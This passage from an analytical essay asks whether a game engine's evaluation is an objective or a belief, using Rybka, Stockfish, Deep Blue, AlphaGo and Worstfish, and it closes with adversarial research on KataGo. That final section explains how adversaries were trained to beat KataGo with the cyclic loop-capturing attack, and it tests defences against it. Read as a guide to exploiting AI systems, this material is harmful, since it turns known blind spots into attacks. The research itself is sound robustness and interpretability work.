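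In the same year, Nakamura beat Rybka, then the top engine, in a game with three minutes per player. SamCopeland, who watched these contests live, writes in *Hikaru Nakamura Crushes Computer In Blitz Chess* that Nakamura closed the position and twice offered a rook for a minor piece (a bishop or knight). Rybka then pressed too hard while trying to avoid a fifty-move draw.

Two such trades are worth 4 points by Shannon's weights. An engine that scores itself at +4 and a draw at 0 will look for any move that restarts the fifty-move count. If it gives away a pawn to open the position, it still scores itself at +3, far above a draw. But if the lead is worthless while the position stays blocked, and the opponent's pieces become dangerous once it opens, the engine has turned a draw into a loss. Rybka's actual scores from the game may have been different, but any large false lead could have the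 same effect.

Rybka's makers knew about the weakness. In ChessBase's *The Milov vs Rybka handicap match*, one of them listed lessons from a match in which Rybka gave its human opponent a head start. The first was to do more to avoid blocked positions, although Rybka 3 handled them much better than earlier versions had. He added that when Rybka was behind in material, it often closed the position itself to make a draw more likely. A goal of gaining material can't explain that habit, because closing the position doesn't win any back.

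### When the search finds the result

In a fortress, the result may lie a hundred plies away, but in Plaskett's puzzle a deep search can reach it. Gijs van Breukelen composed it in 1970, and the grandmaster James Plaskett made it famous in 1987 by showing it to players at a tournament in Brussels. Only the former world champion Mikhail Tal solved it. White is well behind in material but can win by giving two checks with a knight and then letting Black's king take the knight. The original puzzle has a flaw that lets Black avoid checkmate, though White still wins. A corrected version leads to a forced checkmate in 29 plies.

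Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2022), in *Chess AI*, gave the puzzle to Stockfish 14 and Leela and averaged five runs of each test.

| Engine and version of the puzzle | Amount of search | Score for the winning first move |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, original | Depth 30 | Not among its top five, which ranged from -3.62 to -5.12 |
| Stockfish, original | Depth 39 | +5.44 |
| Stockfish, corrected | Depth 40 | Forced checkmate |
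| Leela, corrected | 60 million positions | -5.61 |

Stockfish used the same evaluation function in the first two rows. Its score changed from losing to winning because it had searched further. In the corrected puzzle, the search reached checkmate, and the terminal score overrode every estimate along the way. Stockfish would then sacrifice the knight, just as Shannon's machine would sacrifice its queen.

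But a bad estimate can delay its own correction, because it influences where the engine looks. Stockfish searches unpromising moves less deeply, and Maharaj and colleagues think it put the knight sacrifice near the end of its list because the alternatives kept more material. The checkmate was 29 plies deep, but Stockfish found it only after its depth counter had reached about 40. According to Stockfish's FAQ, the engine discards more than 90 per cent of moves, and so misses some short checkmates that a plain minimax search would find sooner.

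Leela used 92 per cent of its search on another first move and only 0.36 per cent on the right one. After Maharaj and colleagues played the right move for it, Leela found the checkmate within about 5.5 million positions, whereas Stockfish needed about 500 million. Leela could recognise the win once it searched the right move, but its initial estimates had directed almost all of its search elsewhere.

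### When the search finds nothing

The search seldom reaches the end of a game, so a programmer could delete the code that scores checkmate and the engine would probably still play the same opening moves. Deleting king safety from the evaluation could change those moves at once. This is the main argument for calling the evaluation an objective. As long as the evaluation alone decides the moves, the engine in effect pursues material, space or whatever else scores highly, and its programmers hope that this leads to wins.

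Hsu's remark that chess computers optimize precisely what they are told to seems to support this view, but he blamed the resulting strange behaviour on a lack of common sense. His remedy was to add chess knowledge that no chess book covered, and his slides for Hot Chips, a conference on processor design, set the aim of creating an evaluation term for every known computer weakness. In the article containing the remark, he also explained that an evaluation could estimate the chances of winning, drawing or losing, but that programs usually counted pawns instead. He evidently regarded a bad score as a gap in the machine's knowledge.

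Treating material as an engine's objective can be more useful for predicting its play than knowing that it plays to win. Nakamura's method worked because he expected Rybka to accept material and overrate it. Someone who knew only that Rybka was playing to win would have had no reason to offer it rooks. But this prediction fails as the fifty-move limit nears. A player who only wanted more pieces could keep them safe behind the blockade and accept the draw. Rybka took risks to avoid the draw, which makes sense if it was trying to win and thought it was ahead.

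Deep Blue raises a further difficulty for the view that the evaluation function is the objective. Before each search, a program on its main computer set the feature values to suit the current position, and many of them stayed fixed until the search ended. The same future position could therefore get different scores in searches one move apart. It is more natural to describe this as Deep Blue revising its estimate of the same thing than as Deep Blue having a new objective on almost every move. Campbell and colleagues regarded the fixed values as a defect, because some became outdated when the search passed a major change such as a trade of queens.

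None of this helps an observer who has only the moves, as the example of the material bonus showed.

### Replacing the evaluation with exact results

Endgame tables offer a way to test the two readings inside the program. A table lists the exact result, with best play, of every position with a certain small set of pieces. Deep Blue had tables for all positions with five or fewer pieces, counting kings and pawns, and for some with six. When its search reached a listed position, it scored the position by the table's result and used the evaluation only to break ties. Stockfish similarly scores a table win at 200 pawns, minus a hundredth of a pawn for each ply needed to reach it. A score of 199.50 therefore means that Stockfish can force a winning table position within 25 moves.

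Suppose an engine can choose between two endgames. In one it has a rook and a pawn against a rook, which its evaluation scores at +1, but the table lists the position as a draw. In the other, material is level and the evaluation gives 0, but the table lists a win. The engine chooses the extra pawn without the tables and the win with them. The programmer has replaced an estimate with the correct result, without changing the terminal scores, and the engine now wins more often. We would expect this if the evaluation was a belief about the result. If the engine had wanted the pawn for its own sake, learning that the game would be drawn would have given it no reason to give up the pawn.

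One could define the objective as whatever number the search maximizes, and reply that the programmer has installed a new objective. Experiments cannot refute this definition, but it implies that every additional table changes the objective again, even though each change makes the engine better at reaching the same results. It also leaves out the programmers' rule in the code that a known result always outranks an estimate.

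The tie-breaking rule is harder to classify. Among several drawn endgames, Deep Blue chose the one with the best evaluation. The tables had already settled the result with best play, but the evaluation might still help predict which draw a human opponent was more likely to lose. Against an opponent with the same tables, the rule would gain nothing, and one could just as well say that finishing with more material was part of Deep Blue's objective. The matches offer little evidence either way, since only the fourth game in 1997 came near an endgame that the tables covered.

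The players in a second experiment by Zahavy and colleagues do have an extra objective in their evaluation. Zahavy and colleagues trained a team of ten AlphaZero players that shared one network, and gave nine of them an additional reward for reaching positions unlike those of their most similar teammate. The reward fell to zero once the two were different enough. In the search, each of the nine players scored a position as:

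v = λ · (expected result) + (1 − λ) · (expected reward for being different)

Even with a perfect forecast of the result, a player that is also rewarded for being different might still choose a more unusual game over the surest win. The tenth player received no such reward, and it did as well as an ordinary AlphaZero or better on most of the puzzle sets. It had the same objective as the ordinary program, but sharing a network with the other players had probably improved its estimates.

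A reader can tell the two terms apart because the network computes them as separate outputs, each trained on its own target. If Zahavy and colleagues had trained a single output on the combined reward, the program could have played much the same way, but a reader could not have told how much of its score for a position was forecast and how much was preference.

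## Combining values and choosing the move

An engine with good estimates can still play badly if its backup rule combines them poorly or its selection rule picks the wrong move. Either rule can make an engine built to win look reckless, or even built to lose.

### What minimax and averaging assume

Suppose an engine has two moves, and the opponent has three replies to each. The table gives the engine's estimated chance of winning after each reply.

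| Engine's move | First reply | Second reply | Third reply | Lowest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solid | 55% | 60% | 65% | 55% | 60% |
| Risky | 40% | 80% | 90% | 40% | 70% |

Minimax uses the lowest value and plays the solid move, while averaging plays the risky one. Both programs have the same estimates and objective but assume different opponents. Minimax assumes that the opponent picks the best reply according to the engine's own estimates, including any mistakes in them. A plain average assumes that the opponent picks a reply at random.

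Real opponents fall somewhere in between. If the opponent finds the first reply with probability q and otherwise chooses at random between the other two, the engine's chances in per cent are:

Solid: 62.5 − 7.5q

Risky: 85 − 45q

The risky move is better whenever q is below 0.6. An observer who saw an engine play it might conclude that the engine's objective favors risk, when the engine chose the move only because its search models its opponent as weak.

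Taking the lowest value could also reflect a preference for safety rather than a forecast about the opponent. Code can distinguish the two in backgammon, where programs typically average over the dice rolls and use minimax only for the players' choices. A program designed simply for safety would also use the value of the worst roll. Chess has no dice, so a chess program's code can't be checked this way.

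As Monte Carlo tree search runs longer, more of its visits go to the opponent's good replies, so its move values in effect reflect play against a stronger opponent.

### When looking further makes play worse

The depth test for the horizon effect relied on deeper search giving a better picture of the game, but in some games it gives a worse one. The computer scientist Dana Nau proved in his 1979 doctoral thesis that, in a large class of model games, searching deeper with minimax makes the choice of move worse, until it is little better than random. Nau called this effect pathology. Don Beal found a similar effect in a simple model in 1980. The effect lasts only until the search reaches the end of the game, where the scores are exact.

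A small model shows the mechanism. Every position has two moves and is either won or lost for the player to move. It is won if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent. Wins and losses are scattered at random, and about 62 per cent of positions are won because that share stays the same at every depth. The evaluation function gets each position wrong 10 per cent of the time, independently of the others.

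When the engine searches one ply deeper, it identifies a lost position only if it correctly evaluates both moves as wins for the opponent. The probability of this is 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, so its error rate for lost positions rises from 10 to 19 per cent. For won positions the rate falls to about 7 per cent, which doesn't make up for the rise. Repeating this calculation at each ply gives the overall error rate for the position at the top of the tree.

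| Depth of search in plies | Share of positions misjudged |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% |
| 2 | 14.1% |
| 4 | 19.3% |
| 6 | 25.4% |

Minimax selects the highest and lowest values, and a value may be extreme because it is wrong. A deeper search evaluates more positions, so there are more wrong values it could select.

Chess mostly avoids this growth in errors because neighbouring positions resemble each other. A player who is a queen ahead usually wins after most sensible moves, so misjudging one of them seldom makes the position look lost. In the model, a small error rate is multiplied by about 2(1 − s) every two plies, where s is the share of won positions in which both moves win. If results are scattered at random, s is about 0.24 and the error rate grows by about half. It shrinks if s is above one half.

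Nau tested this explanation in 1982 on a game Judea Pearl devised, in which players take turns cutting up a board of ones and zeros and discarding part of it until one square decides the winner. Searching deeper led to worse play when Nau filled the squares independently, but this pathology disappeared when he filled them so that nearby squares tended to agree.

Pearl offered another explanation in 1983. Estimates usually improve as the end of a game approaches, but he doubted that they improve fast enough to offset the growth in errors. He gave more weight to early endings, such as a checkmate after a blunder. The search scores these positions exactly, so they add no errors.

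Over whole games, chess programs have gained a great deal from searching deeper. But in *When Is It Better Not to Look Ahead?* (2010), Nau, Luštrek and colleagues found situations in two chess endgames where deeper search led to worse decisions.

The earlier test of an engine's objective looked for the result that the engine reaches more often as its search improves. Pathology limits this test. In Pearl's game with independent squares, an engine written to win would win less often with a deeper search, even with correct terminal scores and minimax code. Before using the test, an experimenter has to check that deeper search helps in the game at hand. One way is to replace the estimates with exact results. If the engine then plays perfectly, its errors came from the estimates and from the way minimax combined them.

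### Traps that an average hides

Sudden endings help minimax but can mislead a program that averages. Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman studied them in *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning* (2010). They define a trap's depth as the number of plies within which the opponent can force a win after the wrong move.

Suppose an engine makes such a move and the opponent has 30 replies, one of which forces checkmate. Whatever the engine answers, one of the opponent's next 30 moves is mate. Every other line is worth +0.2 to the engine, where a win is 1 and a loss is -1. A line chosen at random ends in mate only once in 900 tries, so the average for the losing move is:

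(899 × 0.2 − 1) / 900 ≈ 0.199

Minimax gives the move its true value of -1 as soon as the search is deep enough to reach the mate. A program that averaged random lines would choose it over a safe move worth +0.15.

Monte Carlo tree search does better than random sampling because it visits some moves more than others. But it still has to find the mate, then visit it often enough to lower an average built from many harmless lines. Ramanujan and colleagues tested UCT, a standard form of the search, before programs combined it with learned networks. They found that shallow traps are surprisingly common in chess, even in grandmasters' games, and that UCT failed to recognise them while spending much of its effort on far deeper lines. Such traps are unlikely in Go, which has no checkmate to end the game early. This helps explain why averaging succeeded in Go while minimax still dominated chess.

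Averaging also weakens an argument for treating the evaluation as a belief. Once a minimax search finds a forced result, the terminal score replaces the estimates for the positions leading to it. In an average, that score is only one number among hundreds, so a move that allows checkmate can still look good, even if the engine scores the checkmate correctly and its search may have reached it. Some Monte Carlo programs deal with this by marking positions whose result the search has proved and passing those results back by minimax. An inspector who finds correct terminal scores in a program therefore also needs to know how much they count when the search reaches them.

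### AlphaGo's fourth game against Lee Sedol

Lee had lost three games to AlphaGo when they played the fourth on 13 March 2016. According to Google's blog on the match, *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016), AlphaGo held a strong position for the first half. Lee, playing White, then wedged a stone into the centre at move 78. Google later put the chance of anyone playing that move at 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo answered with a mistake at move 79.

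AlphaGo's estimate of its chance of winning didn't reflect the mistake at first. In NPR's *After three losses, master Go player scores a win against computer* (2016), Hassabis reports that the value network gave AlphaGo about a 70 per cent chance of winning at move 79 and that the figure "dived" at move 87. AlphaGo then played a run of poor moves, up to about move 101. It resigned after move 180, under a rule that ended the game when its estimated chance of winning fell below 20 per cent.

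AlphaGo's mistake at move 79 and its poor moves from 87 onwards need separate explanations, because it estimated that it was well ahead at move 79, but that estimate had collapsed by move 87.

The 1 in 10,000 figure only partly explains AlphaGo's failure. Silver and colleagues had trained AlphaGo's policy network on games between human experts, so the figure estimates how likely a human was to play the move, not how strong the move was. The low probability probably led the search to spend few visits on move 78 before Lee played it. But after he did, AlphaGo could search from the new position and had time to look for a reply.

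AlphaGo had a good answer to Lee's move. The American Go E-Journal reported that Redmond, who commentated on the match, was convinced the move didn't work, and that DeepMind was still trying to understand the error. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020), a computer review of the game, found that KataGo would play a calm reply and keep a comfortable lead. AlphaGo's high estimate before its reply may therefore have been justified. Its error was to keep that estimate after choosing a reply that lost the lead.

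Aja Huang, a DeepMind programmer who placed AlphaGo's stones on the board during the match, discussed the mistake in a talk at Leiden that June. A forum thread started by wineandgolover, *AlphaGo "Bug" Is Fixed*, includes another user's notes on the talk. Huang listed two possible causes on a slide, each with a question mark: a horizon effect, with the answer too deep in the tree, and a weak value network, trained on too few similar positions. According to the slide, the latest version had fixed the problem, and the note-taker gathered that the fix came mostly from more training.

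The effect of more training is consistent with both causes. Training could have improved the value network's judgement of the position, or led the policy network to propose the right moves, so that the same amount of search reached further along the important line. To tell the causes apart, an experimenter could run the old networks with much more search, then run the new value network with the old policy network and the old search time. Averaging is unlikely to be the main cause of move 79, since KataGo also averages and handles the position. Either of Huang's explanations would mean that the move came from a wrong belief.

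### Threats that only work if the opponent ignores them

Kierulf, who writes Go software, blames averaging for AlphaGo's later futile threats, such as moves 87 and 161. He argues that the search would have found the correct reply to each threat, but it also spent some visits on lines where Lee played elsewhere and the threat succeeded, which raised the threat's average value.

His explanation also accounts for the timing. Suppose a threat lowers AlphaGo's chance of winning by 3 percentage points if the opponent answers it, because it uses up a future opportunity, and raises that chance to 95 per cent if the opponent doesn't.

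| | Ordinary move | Threat, answered | Threat, ignored | Share of visits to "ignored" that makes the threat look better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo ahead | 70% | 67% | 95% | More than 10.7% |
| AlphaGo behind | 30% | 27% | 95% | More than 4.4% |

A program that is ahead gains little if its opponent ignores a threat, so a few visits wasted on that reply don't matter. When the program is behind, the same visits can be enough to change its move. Minimax would reject the threat in both rows.

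Mile Gu, a physicist at Nanyang Technological University quoted by 9to5Google, gave an explanation based more on the terminal score. He argued that a losing program that maximizes its chance of winning will choose moves that turn the game around unless the opponent finds the one correct point. Such moves make sense if the opponent might miss that point, but they are hard to defend when the correct reply is obvious to any strong player. Gu's account therefore works only if the program forecast that Lee might overlook an easy reply, and Kierulf's account explains how averaging could have produced that forecast.

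Kierulf based his diagnosis on the moves and the published design, without access to AlphaGo's search. A direct test would search the position before move 87 again with the same networks, but use minimax to decide whether the opponent answers a threat. If AlphaGo no longer played the threat, the backup rule would be the cause. If it still did, the value network might be misjudging the position after the correct answer. The threats may also have delayed a bad outcome past the search horizon, in which case more search should stop AlphaGo from playing them.

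Kierulf describes one remedy, which he used in his program SmartGo. When the program is behind, it secretly adjusts the points that White gets for moving second until it rates its own chances as good. It then plays solid moves that would win under the adjusted count, and may get back into the real game if the opponent makes a mistake. Kierulf added this adjustment to help the program win, but someone who saw only the adjustment in the code could think the program had the wrong aim, because it scores some lost games as wins.

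### Playing the worst move on purpose

After the backup rule gives each move a value, the program still has to choose a move. Tom Murphy's *Elo World*, a paper in the proceedings of the humorous computer science conference Sigbovik 2019, compares deliberately odd chess players. One of them, Worstfish, uses Stockfish to evaluate its legal moves and plays the one with the lowest value.

A later bot on the chess website Lichess uses the same idea. It gives Stockfish 14 a tenth of a second to evaluate each legal move, or a tenth of the remaining time if that is less, and plays the worst one. Its maker says the challenge is to lose to it, which can be hard. One of its games, against a player rated 1154, ended in a draw by repetition.

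Almost everything an inspector might read in Worstfish, including the terminal scores, the evaluation and the minimax search, comes from Stockfish, which plays to win. Worstfish reverses only the last step, choosing the move with the lowest score instead of the highest. This changes the play because the scores aren't reversed too, as they are when a minimizer plays the same moves as a maximizer.

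Worstfish also differs from an engine with its terminal scores reversed. Suppose one move gives away the queen and another exposes the king. After the second, the engine could defend and stay only half a pawn behind, or it could walk into checkmate on its next turn. A player that planned to lose would expose its king. Worstfish gives away the queen because Stockfish's search assumes good defence from then on. That assumption is false for Worstfish, which will pick the worst move again on its next turn.

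It is still reasonable to say that Worstfish's objective is to lose. A more accurate search makes it better at finding losing moves, even though the search was written for a player trying to win. Someone who inspected only the search and the evaluation would conclude that the objective is to win.

In the online discussion *Chess Elo of random play*, a commenter imagines an engine that flips a coin before each game and plays as Stockfish on heads and Worstfish on tails. It would win about half its games against almost anyone, beginner or world champion, so judging by its results, it would seem exactly as strong as whoever it was facing. The code would show both selection rules, but an inspector would also need to know how the coin landed to tell which one applied in a particular game.

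### Stockfish's skill setting

Stockfish has its own way of playing below its strength. Users can set a skill level from 0 to 20, and below the maximum the program deliberately passes over good moves. In the usual form of the code, it keeps at least the four best moves and gives each a new score:

new score = v + [w(t − v) + d·r] / 128

Here v is the move's value and t is the value of the best move. The weakness w is 120 minus twice the skill level. The spread d is the gap between the best and worst candidates, capped at one pawn, and r is a random whole number from 0 to w − 1. The program plays the move with the highest new score. It chooses early in the search, at a depth that rises with the skill level, so a low setting also means less look-ahead.

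At level 0, w is 120, so the formula shrinks the gap between any move and the best one to a sixteenth. It then adds a random bonus of up to 0.93 of the spread. The table shows three selection rules applied to the same search result.

| Move | Value in pawns | Full-strength Stockfish | Skill level 0 | Worstfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | +0.6 | Always | About 29% | Never |
| b | +0.4 | Never | About 27% | Never |
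| c | 0.0 | Never | About 24% | Never |
| d | -0.4 | Never | About 20% | Never |
| e | -9.0 | Never | Never | Always |

The weakened engine keeps only four candidates, so it never considers giving away the queen with move e. It still plays a checkmate its search has found, because a mate score is so far above the others that even a sixteenth of the gap outweighs the random bonus. The engine is playing to win with a handicap. The search values the weak moves correctly and the program chooses them anyway, so they don't come from a wrong valuation.

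The skill setting is another case where the designers' purpose differs from the number the search maximizes. The programmers wanted to give weaker players a reasonable game, which includes having the engine lose sometimes, but neither the terminal score nor the evaluation reflects that goal. An observer who saw only the moves might attribute the weak play to random errors and would be nearly right, because the programmers added randomness to the choice of move.

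### Deep Blue's rook move

In the first game of the 1997 match, Deep Blue's selection rule behaved in a way nobody intended. On its 44th move, the machine made an odd rook move to the far end of the board, and the game ended a move later. Two claims about this move have become popular: that a program fault caused it, and that Kasparov took it for a sign of deep calculation.

Two of the machine's builders support the first claim. Campbell, whose account also appears in the radio report mentioned earlier, told the statistician Nate Silver that the machine had been unable to select a move and picked one at random, according to an article by Klint Finley that Chess Daily News reprinted. Nautilus' *Why the Chess Computer Deep Blue Played Like a Human* (2014) cites Hsu's book on the project, which attributes a mysterious move in the match to a bug that kept the program from playing the move it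 had calculated to be best. Campbell and Hsu differ on whether the choice was random, but both say the program failed to play its best move.

In Scientific American's *20 Years after Deep Blue*, Campbell describes how the chess chips calculated values for the positions they were given, while software on the main computer collected those values and decided on the move. The software could therefore choose the wrong move even if every value was right.

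The evidence for the second claim is much weaker. It is largely Silver's argument that Kasparov saw the move as a sign of superior intelligence, and Kasparov's aide denied that the move had any effect. In a radio essay for the University of Houston, Andy Boyd accepts that the move had an impact but says nobody will ever fully understand how it affected Kasparov's play.

Some of the evidence usually offered for the claim seems to concern a different move. Finley notes that accounts differ on whether the move came at the end of the first game or the beginning of the second. He quotes the grandmaster Yasser Seirawan, who admired an "incredibly refined move, of defending while ahead" that upset Kasparov. But Deep Blue was losing when it made the faulty rook move, and it lost that game. Nautilus quotes Kasparov as saying that the machine refused a "decisive short-term advantage" and showed a human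 sense of danger, but Deep Blue had no such advantage at the end of the first game. Both remarks better fit the second game, which Deep Blue won.

There is good evidence that Deep Blue's play impressed Kasparov, but only second-hand evidence that the faulty move did. The popular story may have combined the bug from one game with his admiration for its play in another.

The fault could also have affected later games in the match, since Nautilus reports that the team didn't fix it until after the fourth.

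### Comparing the search with the move played

To explain an odd move, an inspector can start by using the program's backup rule to recompute the value of each available move from the values stored at the ends of the tree. If the results differ from the program's own values, the code is faulty. If they match, the inspector can try a different backup rule on the same tree. If a move scores well under averaging but badly under minimax, its good score depends on the program's assumptions about how the opponent will reply. The visit counts show how much weight each reply received.

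The inspector then compares the values of the available moves with the move the program selected. Full-strength Stockfish picks the move with the highest value, Worstfish the one with the lowest, and a weakened Stockfish one near the top. A single position may not be enough to tell a weakened Stockfish from a faulty one, so the inspector also needs the skill level, any random numbers used and any mode chosen before the game. Some decisions bypass the search, such as AlphaGo's use of a threshold to decide when to resign. Resigning can never improve a program's chance of winning, but DeepMind added the rule to match what human professionals do.

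Finally, the selected move has to be the one played. Checking this requires very little of the log. The first move of Deep Blue's printed principal line should have been enough to show that the machine had played a different move.

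## Adversarial attacks on Go programs

Wang and colleagues barred KataGo from passing too soon, then trained a second adversary against it. This adversary wins by capturing stones, so its wins don't depend on a scoring technicality. Its games are therefore a clearer test of whether a very strong program lost because of a wrong objective or a wrong belief.

### Liberties, eyes and loops

A stone in Go stays on the board as long as it has a liberty, an empty point next to it along the lines. Connected stones of one colour form a group and share their liberties. The opponent captures the whole group by filling its last liberty.

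An eye is an empty point that a group surrounds. The opponent can play there only if the move fills the group's last liberty, so a group with two separate eyes is permanently safe. A group without two eyes can still survive by capturing one of the groups around it before it is captured itself. The side with more liberties usually wins this race.

Most groups branch like a tree, but sometimes a group curves round and connects back to itself, with enemy stones inside. Small loops around a single eye are common, but large ones are rare. Wu, KataGo's developer, guesses that large loops whose safety is in doubt occur in fewer than one game in a thousand, and says that one in a professional game usually makes the news in the Go world. The second adversary produces large loops on purpose, a method known as the cyclic attack.

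### Training against a frozen KataGo

KataGo learned by playing itself. Wang and colleagues instead had their adversary play a frozen copy of KataGo, and trained the adversary only on positions where it was to move. They could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. Whenever the adversary's search reached a position where it was KataGo's turn, it drew a move from KataGo's policy network. The search therefore considered the replies KataGo was likely to make, rather than looking for the best reply as an ordinary search would.

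The adversary started with random weights and would have lost every game to a full-strength KataGo, so it first trained against an early version of KataGo's network. It moved on to a stronger version each time it won often enough. After the newest version, it faced that same network with increasing amounts of search. The training took about 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
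|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The adversary used 600 visits per move throughout. KataGo played the first two sets of games with the ban on early passing. It did no better without the ban, losing 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games at 4,096 visits. The team estimates that KataGo is already much stronger than any human at 4,096 visits, and 10 million visits can take over an hour per move on a fast home computer.

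The adversary is weak against opponents other than KataGo. A member of the team who was new to Go beat it twice, by 36.5 and 65.5 points. The adversary also played more than 2,300 games on the Go server KGS and reached a rank of about 17 kyu, a novice's level. In those games, its search still modeled its opponents as KataGo, which may have reduced its wins slightly.

In one typical game, KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move, and its estimated chance of winning passed 90 per cent before move 10. At move 20 the adversary began a small group in one quarter of the board. Any strong player would call the group dead, and KataGo surrounded it and took most of the centre. From move 74 the adversary slowly enclosed these surrounding stones, which had joined into a loop. KataGo could have saved them with a simple move at any time before move 189, and Wang and colleagues think someone who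 had played for only a few months might have found it. After move 189 the loop was lost, though the game went on for another 109 moves.

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer. Pelrine won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on KGS, and also beat it after giving it nine free stones at the start. A professional with that advantage would hardly ever lose. The attack also worked by hand against Leela Zero, another Go program, when it was set to 100,000 visits per move.

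The trained adversary did much worse against other programs, winning 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, but it was modelling both as KataGo. When Wu gave test positions to these two programs and a third, MiniGo, all three badly misjudged the loops.

### KataGo's estimate before the capture

The adversary's wins do not show what KataGo's search was comparing when it ignored the danger, so Wang and colleagues recorded KataGo's estimated chance of winning at every turn. In the games KataGo lost, the estimate typically stayed above 99 per cent for most of the game and then collapsed, often just one move before the capture. The adversary's estimates were less confident and changed more slowly. In one game, KataGo's estimate swung up and down between moves 248 and 272 before settling on a loss.

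More search usually corrects the mistake if the capture is close enough. Pelrine took ten games that KataGo had lost to an earlier version of the adversary and found the last position in each that KataGo could still have won. The team then gave KataGo more search in those positions.

| Visits | Positions where KataGo ranked a winning move first |
|---|---|
| 1,600 (as in the games) | 0 of 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 of 10 |
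| 50,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 250,000 | 7 of 10 |
| 500,000 | 8 of 10 |

The finished adversary had trained against opponents with more search, and it set deeper traps. When KataGo used the weaker search, its last chance to avoid the capture came about six moves beforehand on average. At 10 million visits, it came about eight moves beforehand. In five positions from games that KataGo lost at a million visits, it still chose a losing move after a billion. The result resembles the horizon effect, except that here the opponent moves the loss beyond the reach of the search. KataGo would not need to search that far if its value network judged loops correctly.

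Wang and colleagues also compared pairs of positions that differ by only a stone or two. Only one position in each pair has a complete loop, but in both positions the same groups are safe, the same moves are best, and the scores differ by at most a point. Many versions of KataGo's network rate the two positions very differently.

The researchers then looked inside the network for the difference. KataGo's network passes a position through about 40 layers, each with 256 channels, which are grids of numbers laid over the board. At layer 26, two or three channels changed across the whole board when the researchers broke the loop. The same channels stood out when they compared the original network with one that had since trained on loops. The change was fainter when the looped group was safe anyway, and it disappeared when neither position had a complete loop.

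These channels evidently respond to loops, but the error may not start there, because the original and retrained networks already begin to differ clearly around layer 21.

### Counting around a loop

Wu suspects that the network counts the same liberties or eyes several times. In a convolutional network such as KataGo's, each layer mainly combines information from neighbouring points, so facts about one end of a group reach the other end by passing from stone to stone. A simple way to count liberties is for each stone to take the count arriving from one side, add its own liberties and pass the total on:

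count passed on = own liberties + count received

A program can find a group's total liberties at any stone by adding that stone's own liberties to the counts passed along from each side. In a line of 20 stones with four liberties, each liberty is counted once, so the total is 4. If the line closes into a loop, the counts keep circulating, and after 40 steps they have gone round twice in each direction. A stone with no liberties of its own then receives 8 from each side, for a total of 16. If the opponent's surrounding stones have seven liberties, the loop is losing the capturing race, but this count makes it appear to be winning easily and to need no defence.

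Wu, posting as lightvector in *Ars Technica article about go*, described the same procedure as a walk along the group that continues until it reaches a dead end. The procedure gives the right answer in more than 99.9 per cent of natural games, and even when it miscounts, the looped group is often safe for other reasons. Training therefore puts little pressure on the network to learn a more complicated method that tracks which stones it has already counted.

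A reader doubted that this explanation was complete, because KataGo solves other problems in which the liberties lie inside a group. Wu replied that KataGo's success on those problems supports the hypothesis, since the same network fails when the group forms a large loop. Wu had also edited many positions to break the loop while keeping the inner group surrounded, and the misjudgement disappeared. Wu was more than 70 per cent confident that the explanation is broadly right.

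The edits show that the loop matters, but not that the network counts anything twice. To test for double counting, an experimenter would have to find the activations that track liberties or eyes in ordinary groups, then read the same activations in a loop. If Wu is right, they should be several times too high, and lowering them by hand should make KataGo's estimate fall and its search turn to saving the group.

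Wu recommends starting with eyes. A group with two or more eyes is safe whatever surrounds it, so a network that counts one eye twice should treat the group as safe in any surroundings. The effect of extra liberties would be harder to recognise, because they matter only in comparison with the liberties of neighbouring groups. The channels at layer 26 are an obvious place to look for the count, but they change across the whole board and not just along the group, so they may encode an assessment of the group instead.

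### Three defences

In December 2022, Wu began starting 0.08 per cent of KataGo's training games from positions with loops. By the following May, the original adversary was winning only 5.9 per cent of 2,000 games against the new network without search. But after Wang and colleagues trained it further against that network, the adversary won 47 per cent of 400 games at 4,096 visits, again by capturing loops.

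*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was Wu's, which by then had run for much longer and used more loop positions. The second alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the improved KataGo. The third was a new program that combined KataGo's training method with a transformer, a kind of network in which distant parts of the board can exchange information within one layer.

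In each case they trained an adversary against the defended program and measured how often it won.

| Defended network | Its visits per move | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Extra loop positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Extra loop positions, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| Extra loop positions, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% |
| Extra loop positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 4,096 | 59% |
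| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All of these adversaries captured loops of stones. The May 2024 network had trained on positions from the adversary that beat its predecessor, and that adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65 to 3 per cent. A new adversary that made bigger, more oblong loops then won 75 per cent of its games against the network.

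In each of the nine rounds, the new KataGo usually beat all the earlier adversaries when given at least 16 visits, but the next adversary found a loop of a different size or with different stones inside. Human players hardly notice these variations, because they can defend against all of them by capturing the group inside the loop before the loop itself is captured. KataGo's network evidently learned something narrower than this general defence from each set of examples.

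Some attacks on the final network became less effective with more search. Two adversaries that Tseng and colleagues trained separately against it won 81 and 91 per cent of games at 512 visits, but only 4 and 5 per cent at 4,096. The network was still vulnerable at 4,096 visits, as the adversary in the table shows.

The transformer bears directly on Wu's hypothesis. Wu had said that a transformer might do better or worse and that nobody had tried one. Tseng and colleagues trained theirs from scratch, only through self-play. With 65,536 visits per move, it won two of three games against professionals, so it was not a weak player.

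The researchers set up a position on an 11 by 11 board that contained a loop and that Black was winning. At 512 visits, the transformer gave White a 79.9 per cent chance of winning on average. When they swapped one stone to break the loop, White's chance fell to 1.7 per cent. With the loop intact, increasing the search to 2,048 visits lowered the estimate to 6.5 per cent.

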